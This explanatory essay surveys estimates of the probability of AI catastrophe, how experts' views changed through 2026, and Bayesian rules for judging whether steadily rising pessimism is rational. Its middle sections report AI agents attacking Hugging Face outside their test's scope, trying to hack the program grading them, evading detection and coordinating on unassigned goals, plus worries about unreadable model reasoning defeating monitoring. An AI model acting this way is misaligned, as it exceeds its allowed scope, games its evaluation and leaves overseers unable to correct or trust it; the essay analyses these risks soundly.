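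Language models can also repeat published estimates, which readers may then mistake for new evidence. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including earlier polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks several chatbots about the risk may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree on about 10%.

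## Why people have grown more pessimistic, and why some have not

Some people have become more pessimistic because AGI seems to be coming sooner. Others now think that alignment is harder than it looked, or that companies and governments will not be careful enough. Harder alignment and careless developers make AGI more dangerous, but an earlier arrival does not by itself. The events of 2026 shocked many newcomers to the subject, while some researchers had predicted such events for years and so had less reason to change their minds.

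### AGI seems closer

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors.

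The computer scientist Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In September 2026 he joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) notes that OpenAI has predicted AI capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. His own forecast is several months to several years. He thinks that once machines do all the research, six months could bring more progress in methods than the near-decade since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He calls the evidence for this very uncertain, because diminishing returns and shortages of computing power might slow the process, as Thorstad expects.

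Someone who comes to expect AGI sooner need not think catastrophe more likely overall. Suppose Dora is sure that AGI will arrive this century and thinks it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whenever it arrives. If she raises her probability of AGI by 2035 from 15% to 60%, her estimate of the risk from AGI that arrives by then rises from 3% to 12%, but her estimate for the whole century stays at 20%. The estimate for the century rises only if she also thinks that a fast arrival leaves too little time for alignment research and new laws, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did.

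A year before Amodei's essay, Young (2025), in *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, was reassured that forecasts for AGI seemed to be moving later. He also doubted that growth could continue at the same rate when chips and energy cost so much. One of his readers replied that the data centres would survive a slump and that new owners could buy them cheaply, as happened with fibre-optic networks after the 1990s boom. If Amodei's account of 2026 is accurate, Young has little reason left to be reassured about dates. But Amodei runs a company preparing to sell shares to the public (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and investors like to hear that progress is fast.

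### What the 2026 incidents revealed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack, though nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The agents managed to run code on the company's servers, according to the blogger Michelle Blanc's *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer? (la suite)* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* puts the number of agents at 700. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the program that was grading them, and that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

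Investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. Blanc reports that they wanted the answers to the test. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. In both explanations, the agents pursued their score in ways their makers plainly did not want.

Christiano sees the incidents as support for the old worry that agents trained to maximize reward will seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks the danger is now more than theoretical. If he is right, the incidents raise the probability of catastrophe given AGI, because developers would train more powerful agents in much the same way.

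The incident is weaker evidence than it first seems, though. The agents were taking a hacking test, so attacking the wrong target was a much smaller departure from their task than it would be for a system asked to book a flight. Pursuing a score within one test is also not the same as having long-term goals, which worry Hubinger most.

OpenAI's supervision is partly to blame. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it noticed only after the attack. Whether the year's hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence matters a good deal for a forecast, although the newsletter writer Alberto calls the difference irrelevant in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A company can correct negligence by hiring people and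 watching its systems more closely. If training itself produces bad aims, closer watching helps only until the systems learn to avoid it.

In September, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had that year tried to evade detection, worked together towards goals nobody had given them, and done things that would count as crimes if a person did them. A month later he added that researchers had predicted most such harms years or even decades earlier. People who already believed those predictions learned fairly little from what happened in July, and less than someone who agreed with Garriga-Alonso that alignment would happen by default.

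The incidents also give some reason for optimism. Soares expects people to get no useful warning before a machine can kill everyone, but these incidents gave a warning and did almost no harm. OpenAI itself called it a warning shot, according to Blanc. The optimists described in the Los Angeles Times expect people to find and fix such problems, as they did with the Y2K computer bug. They add that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That report came out several months before the attack, but to cause a loss of control, such systems would still need to become much better at long-term planning and at resisting attempts to shut them down.

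Amodei mainly fears that developers will soon have stronger agents with the same faults. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, but much closer to it than anything so far.

### Reasoning that people can't read

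Garriga-Alonso's optimism rests partly on people being able to read models' written reasoning. The programmer Fernando Borretti thinks this reasoning is getting harder to read. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explains that he once expected alignment to be an ordinary engineering problem, because early language models seemed very human and could discuss morality well. Since about 2024, developers have improved models mainly through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards whatever gets results. Borretti finds that models trained this way write increasingly incomprehensible prose and misbehave more often and more seriously.

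Future models might not reason in words at all. In "neuralese", a model would pass long strings of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next, and no one could simply read them. One of Young's readers reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed there was about an 8% chance per year of a breakthrough of this general kind. At that rate, the chance over five years would be

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34, or 34%

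The reader doubts that the rate will stay constant, because companies keep hiring more researchers and AI speeds up their experiments.

Unreadable reasoning makes a system's bad goals harder to find, which weakens the second step of the hopeful chain, but it doesn't make those goals worse. Borretti's impression of the prose is no substitute for a measurement. Developers also have methods that don't depend on reading the reasoning, such as the lie detector that Cundy and Gleave used on a model's internal activity. They could also agree not to build systems that reason in neuralese, if they trusted each other to keep the agreement.

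### Competition and weaker promises

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He said their safety work could not withstand the pressure they were under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not call it fake.

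Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from making the company's technology sound powerful. This is good evidence that he is sincere, though his forecast could still be wrong. His resignation mainly brought an existing argument to more people. His post had over 100 million views within days, but Fortune (2026) counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people gave much the same warning.

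In February 2026, competition had already led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the pledge no longer applies when Anthropic lacks such a lead, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Carlsmith had warned in 2021 that the least careful developers would put pressure on the others, so people who accepted his argument should not have been very surprised.

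Governments have similar fears about each other. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Neither country wants to stop if it believes the other will continue.

Critics also doubt that OpenAI learned enough from what happened in July. Blanc reports that California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, including once in September, after it had strengthened its security. No court has yet tested these allegations.

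### Efforts to slow down

Companies held back at times in 2026. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it stopped other training and testing of its most capable models with tools, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. These decisions delayed products and probably cost a lot of money, so they are better evidence of caution than any statement. But they came after something had gone wrong, and a company that stops to repair a known fault might still refuse to slow down for a danger that nobody has yet seen.

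Many of the industry's employees want more than repairs. In July, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some of the companies' founders, signed an open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". The Los Angeles Times describes it as a call for the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. Mowshowitz describes it as a milder call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary. Signing a letter is much easier than delaying a product, but each company can learn from the letter that people at its rivals would accept limits too.

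Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or act on their own, and studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models would teach researchers so much that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. "Pacing" does not mean a halt to training. He proposes three steps:

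1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to check that everyone keeps them.

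Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents like the one in July, which happened inside a company before any release.

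By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and Amodei (2026) was now calling for laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These would require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He also welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that the two governments are slightly more willing to cooperate than their public statements imply.

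Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because people can change the odds by building it carefully. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that care matters but complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI can be made safe. He adds that the evaluators have not received the full access Amodei promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. The promise has therefore reduced the danger somewhat less than its announcement suggested.

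### Who changed their minds, and by how much

Yudkowsky's views changed the most, long before these events. In 2000 he helped found the institute that became MIRI to speed up the arrival of AI, which he expected to be friendly. He later accepted that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. According to the mathematician Olle Häggström's *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (2024), Yudkowsky became open about his very dark view of humanity's chances in 2021 and wrote his two bleakest essays in 2022. In early 2023, when the public suddenly began to take the danger seriously, he became slightly more hopeful that people might agree not to build such machines, but no more hopeful about alignment.

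Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. Scribner reports that he gave the same range in August 2026 and called all such numbers wild guesses. By November he was more alarmed about how soon the danger might arrive. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that, after hearing Christiano lecture in Toronto, Hinton found it terrifying that AI might take control within 18 months.

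In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) admits that he long played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the danger was remote and that others would deal with it in time. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, he could no longer believe this. He was no less worried by late 2026. In October he urged researchers who care about safety to leave the leading companies, and CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* took its title from an interview with him in November.

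Christiano's change is the most surprising, since Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, describes him as a longstanding believer in gradual, safe progress. His statements that autumn answer different questions:

| Date (2026) | What he was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
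| September | The same within three years | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover if companies build as fast as they can | About 50% |
| 16 November | Loss of control within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

The September figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. If nothing happens in the first year, the implied risk over the next two years is about 11.5%, or roughly 6% a year.

Blanc concludes that in two months his one-year estimate rose from 4% to about 10%, and his three-year estimate from 15% to one in two if nobody restrains the race. This may be a misreading. Four is 2.5 times smaller than ten but four times larger than one, so a person who thinks in ratios could call 4% "nearer 10% than 1%". The 50% applies only if companies race without restraint. Someone who gives such a race a 25% chance, and puts the risk at 3.3% otherwise, still gets about 15%:

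0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 3.3% ≈ 15%

Christiano also told his audience in Toronto that the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies, so he may well have become more worried, though the numbers alone don't prove it. None of the numbers is a probability of extinction, although he thinks most people could die if humans lose control of a superintelligence.

After Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found replies like this more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's post made his view public, but it is poor evidence that he had become more pessimistic. He had given substantial probabilities to catastrophic alignment problems as early as 2024, and had since lowered his estimate for models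 that merely learn to predict text.

In 2023 the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that language models would not destroy humanity, and three years later he wrote that AI would inevitably disempower it. When readers asked what had changed, he answered in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that his rabbit had been ill and he had been in a bad mood. He said he had always expected some kind of successor to humanity, and had only described it more gloomily than usual.

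His fear of extinction had grown for a better reason. In 2023 he thought language models could only talk to people, so they could do harm only by persuading or teaching them. He had not foreseen that the models would write and run software on their own. He now worries most that a terrorist could use AI to create new viruses, especially if competition leads laboratories to remove human checks. Smith's fear doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, since a terrorist could use an obedient one. On one difficult test of practical virology problems, specialists averaged 22.1% in their own fields and an OpenAI model scored 43.8%, though answering questions is much easier than making a virus.

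### People who became less worried

In a September 2025 post, Young, by contrast, lowered his p(doom), which he did not define further, from about 5% to about 1%. He called these numbers "vibes" and wrote the post in about half an hour. To justify this drop, his new evidence would have to be about five times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't.

Several of his reasons concern politics. Many companies were sharing the income from AI, so no single one seemed likely to become more powerful than governments. He pointed out that Tesla has no army and no company has replaced the East India Company, which once ruled much of India. Artists, teachers and many others had come to dislike AI, and he expected them to use any reason they could find to slow it down. He also noted that people have often predicted the end of the world and nearly always been wrong, because they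 saw the problems but not the solutions.

Some of these reasons have held up better than others. Public opposition is now strong, as the polls of September 2026 show. The *Los Angeles Times* reports new California laws on independent checks of AI systems, and a US Senate bill that would ban superintelligence until a regulator has set safety rules. But Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the most advanced work, which weakens the argument that relies on there being many competitors. Past failed prophecies are a fair reason for caution, but few of the earlier prophets were leading experts on the technology they feared.

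Young still worried that humanity might get only one try at AGI, and that rivalry with China might make the United States rush. He thought people would probably get AI right if they had a thousand years, but that having only ten would be a reason to stop now. He gave his 1% estimate before the incidents of 2026, so it shows how a thoughtful person could become less worried on the evidence of 2025, but not what he would think after those incidents.

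Other people saw the same events and stayed fairly calm. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, calls any figure for p(doom) a wild guess but thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than nuclear war. Even Smith is not worried about an army of robots in the near future. Robots are still clumsy, and he expects a machine clever enough to do without people to judge peaceful coexistence a better option than genocide. He also expects many competing AI systems, so if one sabotaged the software in farm machinery, people could probably use another to repair it. As with the thousand defenders against a rebel machine, this safeguard works only if the other systems are trustworthy.

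### Pessimism that can fulfil itself

Häggström distinguishes pessimism about solving alignment from pessimism about people's ability to agree not to build dangerous AI. He used to think that Yudkowsky should hide some of his gloom, because it might discourage the researchers who admired him. A diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, changed his mind. It shows how hard alignment might be on a scale from trivial to impossible, with steps in between for building a steam engine, landing on the Moon and solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Nobody knows where alignment falls on this scale, so Häggström wants experts to say honestly what they think. If Yudkowsky pretended that alignment was easier than he believes, a developer might release a system that only looked safe.

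Believing that alignment is hard does not make alignment much harder. Some researchers may become discouraged, but Häggström expects many to keep working because the nature of intelligence is so interesting. The belief also gives people a stronger reason to hold back from developing AGI.

Believing that nobody else will hold back is different, because cooperation depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to slow down. On an invented scale, each scores 10 if both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 4 if it races, whatever the other does. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 10*p* from slowing down and 4 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 40%. If both companies start with *p* at 50%, both slow down and score 10. If a series of gloomy articles lowers both estimates to 30%, both race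 and score 4. Each company's distrust then turns out to be correct, although neither the technology nor anyone's aims have changed.

Häggström sees this danger in a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment but thought China would never hold back unless a much stronger United States forced it to, so he wanted the United States to race ahead. Häggström considers this combination especially dangerous. Someone who is too confident about alignment and too pessimistic about cooperation would see the race as both safe and necessary.

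Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible could have a similar effect, because other companies and governments pay attention to what he expects. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. His answer would show whether he objects to the pause itself or only doubts that others would join.

Greater trust would not be enough if a company could score 12 by racing while its rival slowed down, because it would do better to race even if it were certain the rival would slow down. The companies would then need laws or penalties that made racing less attractive. With the scores in the first example, outside evaluators could help a great deal even without laws or penalties, by giving each company evidence that the other was really slowing down.

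## When a steady rise in pessimism is rational

If someone's estimated probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to 10%, then 20%, then 30%, they may be learning from events or repeating the same mistake. The rise looks suspicious because anyone who could predict it should have started with a higher estimate. Probability theory limits how likely a rational person's estimate is to rise by a given amount, but several rises in a row can be quite normal within that limit.

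### The average of one's later opinions

The rule behind this limit is *conservation of expected evidence*: a rational person's credence now equals the average of the credences she may hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Let C be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and E an event that would be evidence about it. Either E happens or it doesn't, so

P(C) = P(C and E) + P(C and not E)

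P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

The second line only rewrites each term of the first as a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of its condition. P(C given E) is a Bayesian's credence in C after learning E, so the right-hand side is the average of her possible later credences. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, so the property is also called the *martingale property* of beliefs.

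Suppose Elena gives a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, meaning that AGI built with present methods would cause an existential catastrophe. She thinks a serious warning incident within two years has a probability of 0.8 if AI is dangerous and 0.4 if it isn't. The overall chance of an incident is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

If the incident happens, her credence becomes 0.08 / 0.44, or 18.2%. If the two years pass without one, it becomes 0.02 / 0.56, or 3.6%. The average is where she started:

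0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6% ≈ 10%

The rule covers the size of each change as well as its direction. According to *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a page on the rationality forum LessWrong, a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. So the absence of evidence for a claim is evidence against it, though often very weak.

Elena would break the rule if she moved to 18.2% after an incident but stayed at 10% after two quiet years. Her later credence would then average 13.6%, so she would expect to become more worried just by waiting. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by treating each quiet year as reassuring and each incident as a technical fault with no wider significance.

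### How far an estimate is likely to rise

Felix puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Let *q* be the probability that he will ever reach 50%. No credence can be below zero, so the average of his later credences is at least *q* × 50%. That average has to equal his current 5%, so *q* can be at most 10%. This limit applies even if his credence might later fall back from 50%, because if he decided to stop following the news the first time he reached 50%, the average of the credences he might end up with would still have to be 5%. In general, a rational person should give no more than a 1-in-*x* chance to her credence ever becoming *x* times as large.

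In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith uses this limit to question people who dismiss the danger. He starts with Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, though he notes that Thorstad later called it too generous and doubts that such estimates make methodological sense. Someone who held that estimate should give at most a 1-in-50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If seeing a very impressive new model would raise their estimate to 1%, they must have thought such a model almost impossible. Yet plenty of people who dismissed the danger expected AI to keep improving quickly.

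The limit also applies to people who are waiting for respectable authorities to become worried. Suppose a good paper on the danger in *Nature* would raise someone's credence above 1%, and they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper within ten years. Their credence should already be above 0.1%.

People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face the same limit, because their credence in survival is very small. Someone at 95% should think there is at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 50%. There is no similar limit on how likely a low estimate is to fall. Felix could be 90% sure that his 5% estimate will drop to zero, as long as he thinks there is a 10% chance that it will rise to 50%.

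Carlsmith warns against applying the limit too strictly to tiny probabilities that people make up on the spot. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. The second figure is ten billion times higher, but the change doesn't show that the person reasons badly about anything that matters.

### Why the worry comes late

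Carlsmith wrote his essay shortly after the release of GPT-4, which had alarmed many people who had not been worried before. Their alarm made sense if the model surprised them. But he thinks some of them had already expected AI to improve at about this rate, and didn't let that expectation affect how afraid they were until they could try the model themselves.

He says he made this mistake himself. When someone first told him about the risk in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously, but he could not picture an AI catastrophe the way he could picture a city burning after a nuclear attack. He compares this to soldiers who know that war is terrible but only understand what that means once they are in the trenches. People also know that they will die, yet many take it in only when a doctor tells them they have a few months to live.

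In April 2023 Carlsmith read about an experiment in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated world and held a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel more strongly that he might be living in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that somebody would build a world like this, so the experiment gave him almost no new evidence.

His main example concerns GPT-6, at that time only an imagined future model. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. The estimate today should therefore be

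0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Before seeing such a model, the person may guess that even a scary GPT-6 would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only to 20%. The same calculation then gives 18%. When the model arrives, they raise their estimate to 50% anyway.

A bookmaker could exploit the difference. Suppose the bookmaker offers to buy a ticket from the person for $30, but only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary. The ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. The person expects it to be worth $20 if GPT-6 is scary, so they agree to sell. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary, they will think the ticket is worth $50 but still have to sell it for $30. Nobody could collect the winnings after a catastrophe, but the example shows that the person's two estimates are inconsistent.

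Carlsmith's own 5% had the same fault. It implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems he described became feasible, but when he imagined facing billions of such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would make him. By the 1-in-*x* rule, when he published the estimate, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that he would later more than double it.

People shouldn't always adopt the fear they expect to feel later. A nervous passenger who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once the plane is in the air shouldn't adopt that estimate at the airport. According to Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), people who completely trust their later judgement should believe what they expect their future selves would believe if those selves also had all the evidence available now. The last condition covers cases in which people forget things.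 If Elena knows today that a frightening video is fake, but expects to have forgotten this by next year, she shouldn't adopt the opinion she expects to have of it then.

Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, even if that self is less afraid, because it will have seen systems he can now only imagine. But later calm can be as unreliable as later panic because, as he notes, people quickly get used to new technology and may decide that it can't be the dangerous kind since their own lives still feel normal.

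### Which way the evidence should lead

The expected change in a person's credence must be zero, but the person can often predict the direction of the next change. If Elena is 99% sure who won an election, she should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise her credence to 100%. The 1% chance that her credence will fall to zero balances this small rise.

Evidence also tends to lead people toward the truth. In Elena's original example, her average later credence depends on whether AI really is dangerous:

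| What is true | Average later credence |
|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 0.8 × 18.2% + 0.2 × 3.6% ≈ 15.3% |
| AI is not dangerous | 0.4 × 18.2% + 0.6 × 3.6% ≈ 9.4% |

Elena is 90% sure that AI is not dangerous, so she should usually expect to become calmer.

Carlsmith infers from this that people with low estimates should normally expect good news. They might expect AI progress to stall, researchers to work out what happens inside the models, or tests to find no sign of deception. If they keep becoming more worried, either events have repeatedly surprised them or their original estimate was too low. Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself, when he settled on 5%, whether he really expected to be reassured.

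The same reasoning applies to changes of mind in 2026. If someone had long expected an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and their estimate still doubled afterwards, the doubling needs another explanation.

### Rises that anyone could foresee

Carlsmith explains an important exception with an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her risk of dying is 8% now. She is 80% sure that she won't see a sign, and if she sees none, her risk will rise to 10%. She therefore expects to become more worried about something that probably won't happen.

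AGI may be a similar case. Suppose Hana gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive by 2060, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does. She sees no risk from AI before 2060 otherwise, so her estimate is 20%. When she learns whether AGI is coming, it will rise to 25% or fall to zero:

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 0% = 20%

Hana's estimate of catastrophe is four times as likely to rise as to fall, yet the average of her possible future estimates still equals her current one. In practice, she will learn gradually whether AGI is coming. If the probability she gives AGI rises over the years from 80% to 84%, 88% and 92%, her estimate of catastrophe rises from 20% to 21%, 22% and 23%. She would grow steadily more pessimistic without changing her mind about how dangerous AGI is.

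We may find out whether AGI is dangerous only after it exists. The most likely outcome for Hana, with a probability of 60%, is that her estimate rises to 25% and then drops to zero because AGI turns out to be safe. Before the drop, she may have spent decades rationally growing more worried.

A rise of this kind can go no further than the risk a person already assigned to AGI if it comes. Three people may all give an overall estimate of 5%, but have very different room for a foreseeable rise:

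| Chance that AGI comes | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall estimate now | Estimate once AGI is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 65% | 7.7% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 25% |

The second row uses Carlsmith's 65% from 2021, although the systems he considered need not have been AGI. Learning that they were certain to arrive would not have raised his risk estimate above 10%. To go higher, he had to either find evidence that they were more dangerous than he had thought or admit that his first estimate was wrong. Likewise, someone whose estimate jumps from 5% to 50% only because AGI seems close must have initially thought it had at most a 10% chance of arriving.

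The waterfall example also assumes that the woman can't hear how big the waterfall is. If weaker AI systems give clues about how AGI will behave, people should change their estimate of the danger itself long before AGI arrives. Those who think the danger is small should then usually expect the clues to reassure them.

If a dangerous system might behave perfectly during training, as Hubinger fears, we should expect few clues that it is dangerous. But some pessimists take this idea too far. Carlsmith once heard one say that he would accept empirical arguments for worrying more, but only theoretical arguments for worrying less. This is inconsistent, because if bad behaviour is evidence that AI is dangerous, good behaviour must be at least some evidence that it is safe, even if it is much weaker evidence.

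### A test for changing beliefs

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a real person has followed these rules, because nobody can see what she would have believed if events had gone differently. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) devise a test that uses only a record of her credences. It starts from the idea that a rational person who changes her mind should, on average, also become more certain.

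They measure *movement* by squaring each change in a credence and adding up the squares. They measure *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the credence. This is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single change from *p* to *r*. A little algebra gives

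(*r* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *r*(1 − *r*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *r*)

The left-hand side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. By conservation of expected evidence, the average value of *r* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later step, and so for the whole history.

Now take the person who goes from 5% to 10%, 20% and 30%.

Movement: 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.0225

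Fall in uncertainty: 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.30 × 0.70 = −0.1625

The fall in uncertainty is negative because this person has become less certain. The two numbers should be equal on average over all the histories this person might have had, including those in which the worry went away. They can differ in a single history, even though one positive and one negative number look very bad taken alone.

Suppose the evidence worked as follows. At 5% and again at 10%, there was an even chance that the credence would double or fall to zero. At 20%, there was a two-in-three chance of a rise to 30% and a one-in-three chance of a fall to zero. This person follows the rule at every step, and four histories are possible:

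| History | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0% | 1/2 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 5%, 10%, 0% | 1/4 | 0.0125 | 0.0475 |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 0% | 1/12 | 0.0525 | 0.0475 |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 1/6 | 0.0225 | −0.1625 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The two averages are equal. One rational person in six would have the suspicious history, which is the highest chance that the earlier limit allows for a sixfold rise.

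A single history is strong evidence that someone is irrational only if it is extremely erratic. In the working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that a rational person who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement of 5 or more. Reaching 5 would take about twenty swings between 25% and 75%. A more complicated proof lowers the limit from 5 to about 2.1. For someone who starts at 5%, the simpler proof gives a limit of 0.95, about 42 times the movement in the history above.

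A very smooth history doesn't prove irrationality either. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and has a small chance of making one each day. Each day without a gaffe makes a rational observer a little more confident, until the politician wins. The total movement in the observer's beliefs is tiny, but the observer has not reacted too slowly.

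The test becomes useful when researchers have many histories. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters whose beliefs moved unusually far on one event tended to do the same on others, which suggests a lasting habit. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

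This method would be difficult to apply to p(doom). As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the main version of the test. That would take about 133 independent histories like the one from 5% to 30%. But people who follow AI have all watched the same companies and read about the same incidents, so their histories aren't independent. If a thousand researchers become more worried after the same attack, their histories provide closer to one history's worth of evidence than a thousand.

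The test is also poor at detecting a steady drift in one direction, as Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge. Suppose someone climbs from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. Uncertainty is the same at both ends, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by only 0.045, much less than in the history that stopped at 30%. Yet a rational person at 5% has at most a 1-in-19 chance of ever reaching 95%. The simple limit on rises is therefore better evidence about a long drift than this test is, though one such drift could still be bad luck.

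### Writing down the changes in advance

People who decide beforehand how they will respond to events can check their own reasoning much better than outsiders can. Deciding beforehand also helps them avoid misjudging evidence after it appears. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

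A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the claim, its date and any condition, together with the present credence. "A catastrophe by 2060" stays the same claim every year, but "a catastrophe within ten years" does not.
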